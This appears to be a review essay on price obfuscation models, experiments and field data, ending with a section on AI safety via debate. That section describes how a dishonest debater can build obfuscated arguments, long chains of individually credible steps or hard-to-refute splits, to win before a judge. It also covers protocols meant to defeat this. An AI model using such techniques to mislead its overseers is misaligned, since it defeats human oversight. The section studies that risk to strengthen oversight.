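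Some kinds of delay cost the seller money. For example, a mattress shop that doesn't want customers to compare its prices can have the manufacturer put a different name on the same mattress, and a bank with a complicated fee list has to answer more questions about it. The published article therefore includes a version of the model in which longer delays cost the seller more.

If visits are already slow enough, sellers add no delay in this version, and prices are the same as when delay is free. Otherwise the top price is below the monopoly price, provided that buyers purchase gradually less as the price rises. Near the monopoly price, a small price cut then barely reduces the seller's revenue, while the shorter delay that goes with it saves money. This argument fails when each buyer wants a single unit, as in the example above, because a price cut then reduces the revenue from each sale by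 the full amount of the cut.

Sellers with higher prices don't always delay their visitors more. Ellison and Wolitzky solve a case with four sellers and 30% of buyers informed, in which a seller can choose no delay, a short delay or a long one. Sellers with the lowest prices don't need a delay, and those with slightly higher prices pay for the short one. At still higher prices, a seller would need the long delay to keep its visitors, but that costs too much, so it uses no delay and lets them look at one more seller, after which some come back. At the highest prices hardly any would come back, so the seller pays for the long delay.

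The lowest-priced sellers never delay buyers when doing so costs them money, and the highest-priced seller always delays them the most. If creating delay costs sellers little enough, and the burden on a buyer keeps rising steeply as she spends more time, delay increases steadily with price above some point. Ellison and Wolitzky warn that otherwise a regulator can't tell from two sellers' prices which one obfuscates more.

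### Buyers who don't know how long a search takes

In Ellison and Wolitzky's other model, every hour of shopping is equally burdensome to the buyer, but nobody knows how long it takes to get a price. A visit lasts τ + θ + t, where t is the time the seller adds. The unknown part, θ, is the same for every seller, averages zero and has a lower bound. A buyer sees the price and the total time, but not t.

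A woman who wants her kitchen rebuilt waits three weeks for a builder's quote. She can't tell whether he is stalling or the job is hard to price. If the job is hard to price, the next builder will need three weeks too, so she may accept the quote she has.

In equilibrium, buyers know how much delay to expect at each price, so they subtract it and work out θ correctly. Sellers have to add the delay anyway. If buyers expect a week of padding and one builder leaves it out, they still subtract a week, conclude that quotes come quickly in this trade, and get another quote. Economists call this signal-jamming.

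The top price no longer has to reach the monopoly level. Suppose a seller tries the double deviation and charges slightly more than buyers expected any seller to charge. Buyers have no settled view of how much delay goes with such a price, so they may decide that the seller added nearly all of the wait and that other sellers will be quick, and leave. Many different top prices can therefore be stable.

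Sellers don't know θ either. They have to add enough delay to keep their visitors even when θ takes its lowest value, so they almost always add more than they need. Ellison and Wolitzky call this "excess obfuscation."

If τ is 0.10, shopping time costs exactly x, and θ can be as low as −0.05, the highest top price that sellers can sustain in the earlier two-seller example is 0.95. A buyer who finds this price would save 0.264 on average by visiting the other seller. To deter that visit, it has to take at least 0.264 even when θ is −0.05. A visit then takes 0.314 on average, which exactly equals the value of a first visit. With a higher top price, uninformed buyers would stay at home.

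If θ can be as low as −0.08, the highest sustainable top price drops to 0.92. More uncertainty therefore lowers prices and hurts sellers. Ellison and Wolitzky state that it hurts buyers too, because prices fall only when the extra delay would otherwise keep buyers from shopping.

Their claim about buyers doesn't seem to hold for every equilibrium in the example. The market can also settle at a top price so low that visitors stay without any added delay. This price is 0.18 when θ can fall to −0.05, and 0.07 when it can fall to −0.08. In these equilibria, greater uncertainty makes the good cheaper, so buyers gain from it. The claim is more convincing for markets where sellers add delay.

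### Buyers who walk out

The most serious limit Ellison and Wolitzky admit is that their buyers always stay to hear the price, so if sellers in the model could save money by making people wait, they would all do so. In their example, Bank of America could lower its costs by cutting its customer service staff to one person, but the queue would lengthen and customers would hang up long before they got through.

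The same assumption causes a problem when delay is free. A seller never loses by adding delay, and if some buyers are much more patient than others, a slightly longer delay would always keep somebody from leaving. Sellers would then add delay without limit, and uninformed buyers would stop shopping altogether. Ellison and Wolitzky think that in practice, however, a buyer moves on when a visit takes much longer than she expected.

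An earlier version of their paper let buyers leave before learning the price. They report that many of the main conclusions survive under some conditions, in particular that in equilibrium buyers complete every visit they begin. This suggests that sellers can delay buyers by about as much as the buyers expect, but not much more. It also makes the example in which a buyer waits 0.79 to hear a price of 1 look unrealistic, because she would realise that only expensive sellers take so long, and leave.

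Informed buyers face no delay. Ellison and Wolitzky suggest that these buyers may be experts who learn prices in the course of other work, or people who enjoy shopping. If delay could also stop some of them from comparing prices, the model would be more like Carlin's, and the effect of adding sellers might change.

### Delays that buyers can see in advance

*Ordered Search and Equilibrium Obfuscation* (Wilson 2008, published in 2010) assumes that buyers know how long each seller will take before they choose where to go. Wilson finds that with two sellers, one makes itself hard to reach and the other doesn't, even though buyers' ability to avoid slow sellers would seem to give both a reason to compete to be quick.

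Suppose again that buyers will pay up to 1 and that 30% of them don't mind searching. If both sellers are easy to reach, everybody compares prices, and competition drives them down to zero, the sellers' cost. Now one seller makes itself so hard to find that a visit costs the other 70% of buyers at least 0.168. They all go to its rival instead. The rival can earn 0.70 by charging them 1, so it never charges less than 0.70, even to win the buyers who search freely. The hidden seller can charge 0.70, sell to all of those buyers and earn 0.21. Both sellers are better off than before. (These figures are calculated from Wilson's formulas.)

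Much like the complex shop in Gu and Wenzel's model, the hidden seller gains because its rival stops competing hard. It also charges less, 0.83 on average against the rival's 0.95. Buyers who dislike searching know this, but for them the saving isn't worth the trip. In Ellison and Wolitzky's model with costly delay, by contrast, the seller with the highest price adds the most delay.

Wilson's example is Direct Line, a British car insurer that withdrew from all price comparison sites and spent heavily on advertising that it had. Commentators thought the advertising cost far more than the company saved in commission, which was the popular explanation for the withdrawal. Wilson suggests that a public commitment to being harder to compare, together with low prices, fits his model, but he doesn't test this against data on what Direct Line or its rivals charged.

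The result depends on this commitment. If sellers chose price and search cost at the same time, there would be an equilibrium with no obfuscation and prices of zero. A seller that raised its search cost and its price would lose its customers, because its rival's price wouldn't change. Wilson therefore thinks his model fits slow decisions, such as where to open a shop or what to advertise. He doubts it fits prices that are merely hard to understand, because a seller can rewrite a price list at almost no cost, and a buyer can buy without working out exactly what she will pay.

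With three or more sellers, hiding is profitable only if some search cost is unavoidable. Otherwise, the sellers that remain easy to reach still compete with each other, and prices stay at zero. With an unlimited number of sellers, hiding does not raise a seller's profit. Wilson's simulations suggest that hiding is profitable under a narrower range of conditions as sellers enter, although he calls this evidence very tentative.

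## Market experiments and field data on price complexity

A bank account with more fees usually has more features too, so researchers can rarely isolate the effect of complexity on prices using market data. In a laboratory, they can give every buyer the same good and change only how sellers present the price. They can also change the number of sellers, whose effect differs between Carlin's model and Ellison and Wolitzky's.

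### Splitting a price into sixteen parts

The CFPB ran its experiments at Gettysburg College between 2015 and 2019. The main complexity experiment had 216 participants in 18 sessions. In each round, the software put two sellers and two buyers in a market. A seller paid 100 tokens to supply an object, and a buyer who bought one received 800 tokens minus the price. At the end, 550 tokens were worth a dollar.

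In one version, each seller posted a single price. In the other two, sellers split the price into 8 or 16 parts, and buyers saw the parts but not the total. Standard theory predicts the same price in all three versions, between 100 and 102 tokens, because it assumes that buyers can add up the parts. Each session had 12 rounds of each version in random order, with new roles and partners each round. After each round, everyone saw both sellers' totals.

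| Parts in each price | Average asking price | Average price paid | Purchases from the dearer seller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 180.8 | 159.4 | 1.2% |
| 8 | 266.1 | 236.4 | 12.3% |
| 16 | 292.5 | 271.9 | 17.8% |

Going from 1 part to 16 raised asking prices by 62%, prices paid by 71% and mistakes by 16.6 percentage points. Most of the increase came with the first eight parts. The difference in asking prices between 8 parts and 16 is less certain. When the CFPB treated each session as one observation, it found that chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 13% of the time (p = 0.13).

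Prices at the end of one version carried over into the start of the next, so the price figures come only from the first version played in each session, which leaves six sessions per version.

The CFPB counted a price as most complex when all its parts were different non-zero numbers, and as simplest when they were all the same or zero. Sellers used about 90% of the possible complexity with 8 parts and nearly 80% with 16. These figures are weaker evidence of the sellers' intentions than they seem, because sellers could create a complex price with one click of a button that split a total across the parts at random.

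Sellers with higher prices tended to have more complex prices, as Carlin predicts. The correlation was 0.39 when prices had 8 parts and 0.25 when they had 16. Some of this correlation may arise because a lower price gives the button fewer tokens to scatter, which makes it more likely to produce repeated numbers and therefore a simpler price.

Buyers in the experiment made more mistakes when prices were closer together. The CFPB estimated that narrowing the gap by 10 tokens made a mistake 1.9 percentage points more likely. This differs somewhat from Carlin's model, in which confused buyers choose at random however far apart the prices are.

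Buyers are more likely to notice a large overcharge in a complex price than a small one, so a seller should charge less than Carlin's model implies. Suppose the rival charges 101 tokens and keeps its price as simple as possible. In Carlin's model, the seller's best reply would be a complex price of 800, because confused buyers would pay it as readily as any other. The CFPB fitted a statistical model to its buyers' choices and found that the best reply was a highly complex price of only 114 with 8 parts, or 115 with 16.

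The fitted model still agrees with Carlin's on one point. A seller does best with a higher, more complex price when its rival's price is low, and with a lower, simpler one when its rival's price is high. The CFPB found no combination of prices and complexity levels that both sellers would stick to, though it didn't look for mixed-strategy equilibria.

### Two sellers or four

The CFPB's second experiment had 192 participants in 16 sessions. Each market had two buyers and either two or four sellers, and prices had either 1 part or 16. The CFPB again used only the first version in each session, which gave it 469 markets. Buying from any seller but the cheapest counts as a mistake. The last column of the table shows how many buyers would have to be confused to produce the observed number of mistakes, if confused buyers chose at random and the others never erred.

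| Sellers | Parts in each price | Average asking price | Average price paid | Mistakes | Implied share of confused buyers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 243.3 | 205.7 | 5.6% | 11% |
| 2 | 16 | 399.4 | 348.4 | 14.4% | 29% |
| 4 | 1 | 175.4 | 126.0 | 14.6% | 19% |
| 4 | 16 | 238.8 | 164.5 | 27.8% | 37% |

In the laboratory, when prices had 16 parts, going from two sellers to four cut the average price paid by more than half and the margin over cost by 74%. Carlin's model predicts almost no change in price. In Chioveanu's linear case, the same increase in sellers lowers total profit only from 300 to 289.

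But the margin also fell by 75% when each price was a single number. In theory, two sellers should already have competed that margin away, so something other than confusion was keeping prices up when there were only two. The fall in complex markets may therefore be weak evidence about the effects of complexity.

The CFPB concludes that competition reduces the harm from complexity, based partly on the prices buyers paid. According to its report's summary, complexity raised these prices by 69% with two sellers and 38% with four. The 38% looks like a mistake, because the increase with four sellers was 38.4 tokens on a base of 126.0, or about 30%. The report's conclusion also gives about 30%.

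The extra amount buyers paid because of complexity fell from 143 tokens with two sellers to 38 with four. The proportional effect hardly changed, though, since complexity multiplied the sellers' margin by about 2.4 with two sellers and 2.5 with four. In the CFPB's tests, the effect of complexity also did not differ by a statistically significant amount between two sellers and four.

Prices also varied a lot between groups of participants. The two-seller markets were set up the same way in both experiments, but prices were nearly 30% higher in the second. The firmer result is that buyers paid less with four sellers than with two, whether prices were simple or complex.

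Mistakes, by contrast, rose from 9.9% of purchases with two sellers to 20.1% with four, averaged over simple and complex prices. This rise is not clear evidence for Carlin's prediction, because a longer list of offers produces more mistakes by itself. A buyer who picks at random is wrong half the time with two sellers and three-quarters of the time with four, so mistakes would rise by half even if no more buyers were confused.

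The last column of the table corrects for this, and the implied share of confused buyers still rises by about 8 percentage points. But it rises by the same amount when each price is a single number, which gives sellers no way to add complexity. Part of the reason may be that buyers had little to lose. With four sellers, the cheapest offers were often close to cost, so they were probably close to each other. A buyer who pays 103 tokens when she could have paid 102 loses about a fifth of a cent.

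None of these measures tests Carlin's claim that each seller chooses complexity more often when it has more rivals. A test would compare the complexity sellers chose in two-seller and four-seller markets, a comparison the CFPB doesn't report.

### Kalayci's tests of Carlin's assumptions

Kenan Kalayci built his experiments around Carlin's model and describes them in detail in *Essays in Behavioral Industrial Organization* (2011). In the first test of price complexity, 80 students at the University of Melbourne traded for 30 rounds in markets with two sellers and three buyers. Each seller chose a total price and whether to charge it as one, two or three fees. Buyers had to count the second fee twice and the third fee three times, so fees of 10, 7 and 5 made a total price of 39.

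Buyers who had 10 seconds to choose made mistakes 8% of the time, compared with 2% for those who had 45 seconds. The mistakes cost buyers on average only about 1% of the best available payoff in the faster markets and 0.2% in the slower ones.

Kalayci found that more fees led to more mistakes, as Carlin assumes, but that extra fees on one price had less effect when the other price already had several. For the 10-second markets, he estimated that once one price had three fees, adding fees to the other made mistakes slightly less likely.

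In Chioveanu's terms, this suggests that β is below 1, where complex prices are most common and sellers earn the most. The evidence is rough because it comes from about 400 purchases in markets with at most two sellers.

Kalayci replaced the human buyers with computer programs in some markets to study the sellers separately. The link between high prices and complexity was clearer when the programs followed Carlin's rule than when the buyers were human. So the students playing sellers could find Carlin's strategy when it was profitable, and the weak part of his model seems to be its description of buyers.

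One likely reason is that Kalayci's human buyers, like the CFPB's, made fewer mistakes when prices were further apart, so a seller who charges far more than its rival gains little from complexity. Kalayci concludes that theorists need a more realistic account of how buyers make mistakes.

*Price complexity and buyer confusion in markets* also reports that prices were higher with human buyers than with programs that always found the cheapest offer. This comparison matters because complexity might raise prices without confusing buyers, either by distracting sellers who have to choose the number of fees or by giving them a way to signal each other to keep prices high.

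Kalayci and Potters (2011), in *Buyer confusion and market prices*, tested these explanations in a similar experiment, where sellers complicated the description of a good's quality instead of its price. Sellers could spread the quality over up to five attributes, and buyers had 15 seconds to work out its value. With human buyers, prices were about 4 points higher for each additional attribute. When computer programs that always chose the best offer took the buyers' place, the number of attributes made no difference to prices, so the effect came from the buyers' confusion.

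Buyers' mistakes in that experiment cost them only about 6% of the value of the best good on offer. But the mistakes let sellers charge everybody more, so sellers earned an average of 12 points more per round from human buyers than from the programs. A buyer may be right that the arithmetic isn't worth the trouble for her own purchase, but skipping it may make things worse for other buyers.

Kalayci also compared markets with two and three sellers, using both kinds of complexity. With three sellers, prices were lower and buyers were better off, but sellers' average complexity didn't change. Carlin's model predicts only a small increase, from a 50% chance of a complex price to 58%, which would be easy to miss in an experiment. In later markets with five sellers, where the model predicts 67%, complexity was still no higher. This is the most direct evidence against Carlin's prediction that complexity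 rises with the number of sellers.

The result doesn't support Ellison and Wolitzky's prediction either, since complexity didn't fall. Their mechanism also couldn't operate, because buyers in Kalayci's and the CFPB's markets saw all the offers on one screen and didn't have to decide whether visiting a second seller was worth the time.

### Buyers who have to search

The experiment in Fehr and Wu's (2025) *Obfuscation in Competitive Markets*, a discussion paper that hasn't been peer reviewed, comes closer to a market with search. Six sellers each offer a basic product at a visible price and can attach extra features. A buyer has to spend time looking to learn a feature's value and price, and that time costs her money. The market runs for 20 rounds, so buyers and sellers can learn.

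In one version, buyers valued the extras at more than the extras cost to supply, as they might with a memory upgrade or an extended warranty. Buyers had to search to compare offers, and even in the later rounds sellers kept about a third of the total gains from trade. In a control version, buyers could see the overall value of every offer at once, and prices fell to cost within a few rounds. Competition among six sellers therefore eliminated profits only when buyers could compare offers easily.

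In about 40% of cases, buyers looked at the extras of one product at most. Sellers believed buyers visited about half of the six products and read about half the features of a product with six extras. They tended to put the worst features at the end of the list, where fewer buyers would see them.

When Fehr and Wu made searching more expensive, buyers searched less and sellers charged more for the extras. This supports the basic idea behind search-cost models. Ellison and Wolitzky make a more specific claim, that a slow visit to one seller stops a buyer from going to the next, and the experiment doesn't show that.

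Another version is closer to Carlin's model because its extras only add complexity. In half of the markets in this version, complexity stayed high and sellers took about as much from buyers as they did when the extras were useful. In the other half, complexity declined and buyers ended up with nearly all the gains.

The difference seems to come from buyers who avoided complex products, even when those products were no worse in value or price. Such buyers have the same effect in Edwards's model. Buyers in these markets noticed that the more complex products were usually worse. When extras were useful, the more complex products were usually better, and buyers had little reason to avoid them. So complexity may last longer when it comes with something buyers want.

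The experiment shows that complexity can persist or disappear in markets with six sellers. Every market had six, so the results can't show how complexity changes with the number of sellers.

### Computer parts on a price-comparison site

Field evidence on whether obfuscation is profitable is mixed. Fehr and Wu cite Celerier and Vallee (2017), who found that financial products with more attractive headline returns were more complex, riskier for customers, and earned firms higher markups. Fehr and Wu also cite Hossain and Morgan (2006) and Brown, Hossain and Morgan (2010), who found that sellers who hid surcharges took in no more revenue, and sometimes less.

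There is better evidence that buyers make mistakes outside the laboratory. Kalayci reports that Wilson and Waddams Price (2010) found that British households that switched electricity supplier saved only a quarter to a half of what they could have, and that between 20% and 30% of them became worse off. The CFPB cites a field experiment by Carpenter and colleagues (2021) in which people shown a price disclosure in several parts were more likely to choose a financial product that was plainly worse than another.

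Ellison and Ellison (2009), in *Search, Obfuscation, and Price Elasticities on the Internet*, directly studied sellers' tactics on Pricewatch, a website that listed computer parts from dozens of small retailers, cheapest first. The site should have made prices very easy to compare, but it at first ignored shipping charges when it ranked offers, so retailers listed memory modules for $1 and added $40 for shipping and handling at checkout.

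Pricewatch then made every retailer offer ground shipping for no more than $11. One retailer warned that orders with this shipping might take two weeks to arrive. Others offered no warranty, charged a 20% fee on returns or made the advertised price hard to find on their own sites. Many used a cheap, poor module to attract customers and then tried to sell them a better one. One shop's order page had several upgrades already selected, which the customer had to untick.

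Ellison and Ellison recorded the lowest prices on Pricewatch every hour from May 2000 to May 2001 and matched them to sales and cost data from one firm, whose two websites sold the same modules in three qualities. Demand for the cheapest quality was extremely sensitive to price. In one category of module, a 1% price rise cut sales by roughly a quarter, and dropping from first to seventh on the list cut them by 83%.

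The same drop also cut sales of the medium-quality modules by 66% and of the best by 51%, although their prices weren't on the list. This suggests that people used Pricewatch to choose a few websites and then looked for a better module only on those.

Ellison and Ellison checked this with customers who had bought a medium- or high-quality module from one of the firm's two sites. If these customers had known every price, the listed price of the cheapest module shouldn't have affected which site they chose. But the cheapest module's position on the list affected their choice about as much as the price of the module they bought. Their search was therefore incomplete, as models of search costs assume.

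The firm's average markup was between 8% and 16%, depending on the category. Customers' price sensitivity alone would imply only 4% to 6%. Ellison and Ellison attribute much of the difference to upgrades. A retailer that cuts the price of its cheapest module attracts bargain hunters, who are less likely to buy a better one, so it has less reason to cut. When one of the firm's sites was first on the list for the larger modules, 63% of those it sold were of the cheapest quality, compared with 35% when it was tenth.

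This mechanism works even if customers correctly guess what the upgrades will cost, so the high markups don't measure how much buyers lost through confusion. Ellison and Ellison also had no similar market without obfuscation for comparison, and their sales data came from a single firm.

The Pricewatch evidence fits neither model closely. In Carlin's equilibrium, the cheap sellers keep their prices simple, but on Pricewatch some of the worst small print came with the lowest advertised prices. In Ellison and Wolitzky's model, sellers add less delay once there are enough of them, yet obfuscation was common among Pricewatch's dozens of retailers. However, buyers in that model visit sellers in random order, while Pricewatch sent its users to the top of a list.

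The number of competitors fell briefly in September and October 2000, when only a few retailers could get 256MB modules cheaply, from an obscure supplier they had found. Six or fewer firms were effectively competing, and the firm in the study sold its cheapest modules of that size at about $10 above cost. Markups were higher with fewer sellers, but the data include no measure that could show whether obfuscation changed too.

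## What theory says about finding the flawed step in a debate

Theories of debate treat the judge's time as scarce, much as search-cost models treat the buyer's. In the most encouraging results, the judge needs very little of it. Suppose a computer program takes many steps to answer a yes-or-no question, and Alice says the answer is yes while Bob says no. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras) describes a debate in which Alice first states what the program's memory holds halfway through the run. Bob picks the first or second half, and Alice states what the memory holds in the middle of that half. They keep halving until two neighbouring states remain, and the judge checks whether one step of the program leads from the first to the second.

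A debate about a program of a million steps takes about twenty rounds. The judge also checks that each state Alice gave is valid, which means checking about log₂ T states for a program of T steps, or about twenty here.

In every round, Bob has to know which half is wrong. Here he can find out by running the program himself. If Alice's middle state differs from his, she has made a mistake in the first half, and if it matches, the mistake is in the second. His work grows only slightly faster than T, the work needed to answer the question directly, and he wins even if Alice has unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras call such a debate doubly efficient because it keeps the work manageable for both the judge and the honest debater.

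The method also works when some steps need human judgement. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024), a follow-up to that work, gives the example of reviewing research on whether caffeine helps students learn. The review requires judging whether each study's methods are clearly flawed. Alice writes out the whole review and predicts what a person would decide about each study. Bob names one step he thinks is wrong, and the judge rules on that step alone.

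So the judge checks one step, however long the review is, but Bob may still have to go through all of it to find the mistake. He can do this only because Alice had to write the review out in full.

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) count exactly how many bits a judge has to read. They describe a computation as a circuit, a network of simple logic gates. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob gives the number of a gate whose output doesn't follow from its two inputs. The judge reads that number, the gate's output and its inputs. With s gates, this comes to log₂(s) + 3 bits, or about 23 for a million gates.

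They also prove that a judge must read at least log₂ n bits if the answer depends on all n bits of the question. For a million-bit question, that minimum is about 20 bits, though harder problems may need more. Even for a circuit with a trillion gates, their formula gives only about 43 bits. But they count only the bits the judge reads. They assume the debaters have unlimited computing power, so they don't count the work Bob does to find the faulty gate, and they leave open what happens when that power is limited.

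### A hundred steps that are each 99% credible

An AI system may reach an answer quickly using patterns it learned in training, while an argument a person could check might be far too long to write out. Recursive debate was supposed to solve this problem. Suppose Alice's own reasoning takes 1,000 steps, and each would need another 1,000 to explain to a person, so the full argument has a million steps. In a recursive debate, Alice writes her 1,000 steps, Bob challenges one, and she expands only that one. She writes 2,000 steps in all.

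This saving disappears if Bob can't tell which of the first 1,000 steps to challenge. In what Barnes and Christiano call the obfuscated arguments problem, both debaters know the conclusion is wrong, but each step looks likely to be right and neither can say which step fails.

Suppose Alice makes an argument with 100 steps, each 99% credible, and her conclusion depends on all of them. If errors are independent, the conclusion is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, credible, so it is probably wrong. But if Bob challenges any one step and the judge decides the debate on that step, the judge will find it sound and side with Alice 99 times out of 100.

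The 37% figure assumes that errors in the steps are independent. If the steps share one source, so that they are either all right or all wrong, the conclusion is 99% credible. If exactly one step is wrong and nobody knows which, each step is still 99% credible but the conclusion is certainly false. So a judge who knows only how credible each step is can't tell whether to believe the conclusion.

Bob could tell the judge how the errors are related. He might say that each step is probably true but they can't all be true. But a dishonest Bob can say the same about a sound argument. In both cases the judge sees a long argument and a debater who insists it contains a mistake he can't find. Checking one step tells her almost nothing, and to have a 90% chance of finding a single flaw she would need to check 90 of the 100 steps.

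Barnes and Christiano add that Alice, if her argument is sound, would have a good reply if she could convince the judge that Bob should be able to point to any flaw in it. But she may not know whether that is true, or may know it only from having seen many similar problems, and that intuition is hard to turn into an argument.

They also give a recipe for building such arguments in formal logic. Alice wants to defend a false claim, F. She picks a statement A that, as far as either debater knows, is as likely to be true as false. She then claims that A is true, and that if A is true, so is F. Since F is false, exactly one of these claims is wrong. If A is true, the second is wrong, and if A is false, the first is. (Logicians count "if A, then F" as true when A is false.)

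Alice defends each of the two claims in a similar way, using a new statement each time. She now has four claims, and again exactly one is false. After seven rounds she has 128 claims, each more than 99% likely to be true, and one is false. She only needs a supply of statements whose truth neither debater knows.

She can do something similar in ordinary language. Barnes and Christiano suggest that she pick a subclaim that is probably true if her answer is right, and about 50% likely to be true if her answer is wrong. After doing this many times, she either is defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to support her answer easily.

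### Cheap to build and hard to refute

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* uses the example of a very large number x, the product of two secret primes, to show how much the effort of building an argument can differ from the effort of refuting it.

A computer can quickly tell that a number isn't prime without finding its factors. If 15 were prime, for example, dividing 2¹⁴ by 15 would leave a remainder of 1. The remainder is 4, so 15 isn't prime, but the calculation doesn't reveal its factors, 3 and 5. The Miller–Rabin test uses a refined version of this idea on numbers with hundreds of digits. Factoring a number that size can be so hard that RSA encryption relies on nobody being able to do it.

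Alice claims that x is prime. She divides the numbers between 1 and x into intervals and says that none of them contains a factor. This takes her almost no work, because she only has to write down where each interval begins and ends. Bob can run a primality test and see that she is wrong. But at most two of her intervals contain a factor, and to name one he would have to work out roughly where a factor lies. If he guesses an interval, Alice divides it into smaller ones, and he has the same problem again. To be sure of winning, he would have to factor x.

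Alice turned the original question, which was easy for both debaters, into a set of questions that neither can answer, and Bob loses unless he answers one of them. She doesn't need to know where her own mistake is to do this.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this trick would fool a judge. Bob could explain that it's much easier to check a proof that his test works than a claim about factors, so it's better evidence if nobody finds a mistake in the proof. They worry more about ordinary-looking arguments, in which the judge can't see that one side's steps are harder to check than the other's.

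They conclude that if debaters have limited computing power, people can trust only conclusions that the debaters have the resources to verify. In complexity theory, such conclusions answer questions in the class MA, where a checker with access to random numbers can quickly verify a written proof of manageable length. The original hope was that debate could answer questions in PSPACE, which is thought to be a much larger class.

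It isn't clear how common such extreme cases are. One reply in the discussion of *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* suggests that weak obfuscation is common, but that Bob can usually overcome it with more computing time. Factoring is different because the gap between finding nothing and finding a factor is so wide.

The post also considers a way for Bob to expose Alice's bluff. He multiplies two primes he has chosen, then asks a fresh copy of Alice, which hasn't seen the debate, about the product's factors. He already knows the answer, so if she wrongly claims to know it, he can make that question the subject of the debate and win. This works only if Bob can make up problems with hidden solutions and Alice can't tell them from real ones.

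Bob can't plant a solution this way in every problem. A cryptographic hash function scrambles its input so thoroughly that the best known way to produce a chosen output is trial and error. If the debate depends on whether some input gives one particular output, Bob has to solve the puzzle before he can plant a solution. If the output is allowed to vary, he can pick an input, hash it and use the result as the puzzle's target output.

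Alice could also say that she doesn't know the answer to Bob's test problem. That would count against her only if the test problem was as hard as the one in the debate, and according to the post's discussion, nobody knew how to state this requirement usefully.

### Asking for probabilities instead of the flaw

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, change what Bob has to do. Alice becomes the prover and Bob the estimator, who only has to say how likely each of her subclaims is. Alice then has to show where his probabilities are wrong. The debate goes as follows:

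1. Alice answers the question yes or no, and Bob states the probability that the answer is yes.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too low, too high or about right. She then splits the claim into subclaims that together settle it.
3. Bob says how likely each possible combination of answers to the subclaims is, which also fixes a probability for each subclaim by itself.
4. The software draws one combination at random, using Bob's probabilities, and works out whether it makes the main claim true (1) or false (0). If Alice said Bob's earlier probability was too low, she earns this result minus that probability. If she said it was too high, she earns the reverse.
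5. Alice picks one subclaim, and they repeat the process on it. When a subclaim is simple enough, the judge decides whether it is true, and her verdict replaces the random draw.

Bob loses whatever Alice earns. Alice also gets a small reward at the start if an answer drawn from Bob's first probability agrees with hers. The stakes rise each round, so if Bob gives false probabilities early and Alice catches him later, she more than recovers what she lost.

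Suppose that in the 100-step example Alice defends a false claim and exactly one of her steps is wrong. For simplicity, she splits the claim into all 100 steps at once. Bob gives the claim a probability of zero. He then says that exactly one step is wrong and that each step is equally likely to be wrong, so each has a 99% probability of being correct. These statements are consistent, so Alice earns nothing from comparing them.

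She now has to pick a step. If she says that 99% is too low, she earns 0.01 when the step is sound and loses 0.99 when it isn't. If she can't tell the steps apart, her average gain is zero. In ordinary recursive debate, where Bob had to name the flaw, she would have won 99% of the time. To profit here, she would have to know something about where the flaw is that Bob's probabilities don't reflect.

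This protocol reduces the opponent's work because Bob only has to give probabilities that Alice can't beat, rather than find the flawed step. The judge still has little to check, since she makes one decision at the end of each debate.

Brown-Cohen and Irving prove this with their colleagues in a result called soundness. Let L(x) be the correct answer to question x, A(x) Alice's answer and d the number of levels of splitting. For any strategy Alice uses, Bob has one that holds her average payoff to at most

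P[A(x) = L(x)]/ρ^(d+1) + η.

Here ρ is a number the designers choose based on how robust they expect arguments to be, and η is an error margin that Bob can shrink by using more computing power. If Alice answers only 70% of questions correctly, she can earn at most 70% of 1/ρ^(d+1), plus η.

The computing power Bob needs grows in proportion to q2^(3q)nd²/η², where q is the number of subclaims in each split and n is the length of the question. The factor 2^(3q) is 64 with two subclaims but more than a billion with ten. A split into 100 subclaims is therefore infeasible, and Alice would have to split her argument over several rounds.

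The theorem shows that a good strategy for Bob exists, but not that training will find it. The proof builds his strategy by repeatedly correcting his probabilities wherever Alice could distinguish them from the truth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that nobody could carry out this procedure, because it uses the true answers. The guarantee also holds on average over many questions. Because Bob's strategy depends on Alice's, they recommend updating Bob several times during training for each update to Alice.

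### When a true argument loses

A protocol in which Alice always lost would still be sound, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also prove a completeness result, which says when an honest Alice can win. She must be able to answer all the subclaims correctly, and her argument must be stable. If each condition holds for at least a share 1 − γ of questions, then on at least a share 1 − 2γ of them she can expect to earn at least 1/ρ^(d+1), however powerful Bob is.

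To define stability, let z be the list of true answers to the subclaims and M(z) the answer they give to the main claim. Let z′ be a random list of answers that gets each subclaim wrong with probability at most ε. The split is ρ-stable if, for every ε and every such z′,

P[M(z′) ≠ M(z)] ≤ ρε.

So a small doubt about each subclaim can't add up to a large doubt about the main claim, even if errors follow the most damaging pattern. In a sound 100-step argument that needs every step, the worst pattern is for exactly one randomly chosen step to be wrong. A 1% doubt about each step then overturns the conclusion for certain, so ρ has to be 100.

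By comparison, if 66 of 99 studies found a drug effective, somebody would have to overturn 17 of the 66 to reverse the claim that most studies did. The least conspicuous way is to choose the 17 at random, which gives each of the 66 a 17/66 chance, or about 26%, of being overturned. The split is therefore stable with ρ of about 3.9. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give a value of 4 for two-thirds majorities in general.

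An example with ρ set at 4 and one level of splitting shows why an honest Alice needs stability. If Bob is honest too, she earns 1/4², or 0.0625. Suppose that her claim is true and she defends it with the 100-step argument. Bob lies and gives the claim a probability of zero, then says that exactly one step is wrong and gives each step a 99% chance of being right. His statements are consistent, as they were when the claim was false. Alice picks any step, correctly says that 99% is too low, and earns 0.01. Bob loses 0.01 instead of the 0.0625 he would have lost by being honest, so he does better by lying.

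He can't do this with the drug studies. If he gives the true claim a probability of zero and wants to stay consistent, he has to say that at least 17 of the 66 favourable studies are wrong. At least one of them must then have a probability of 74% or less. Alice picks that study and earns at least 0.26, so Bob would have done better to tell the truth. (These figures are calculated from the protocol's rules.)

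When stability fails, Alice can lose with a true argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because their protocol can't distinguish true unstable arguments from false ones. Bob can still defeat false unstable arguments, since soundness doesn't depend on stability. But debate becomes less useful, because an AI system may know the answer to a question and have no efficient, stable argument for it. If it has even one such argument, training should push it towards using that one.

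Prover-estimator debate is poorly suited to mathematical proofs, because one bad step can ruin a proof. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could write proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check them, and use prover-estimator debate for claims that rest on a lot of uncertain evidence.

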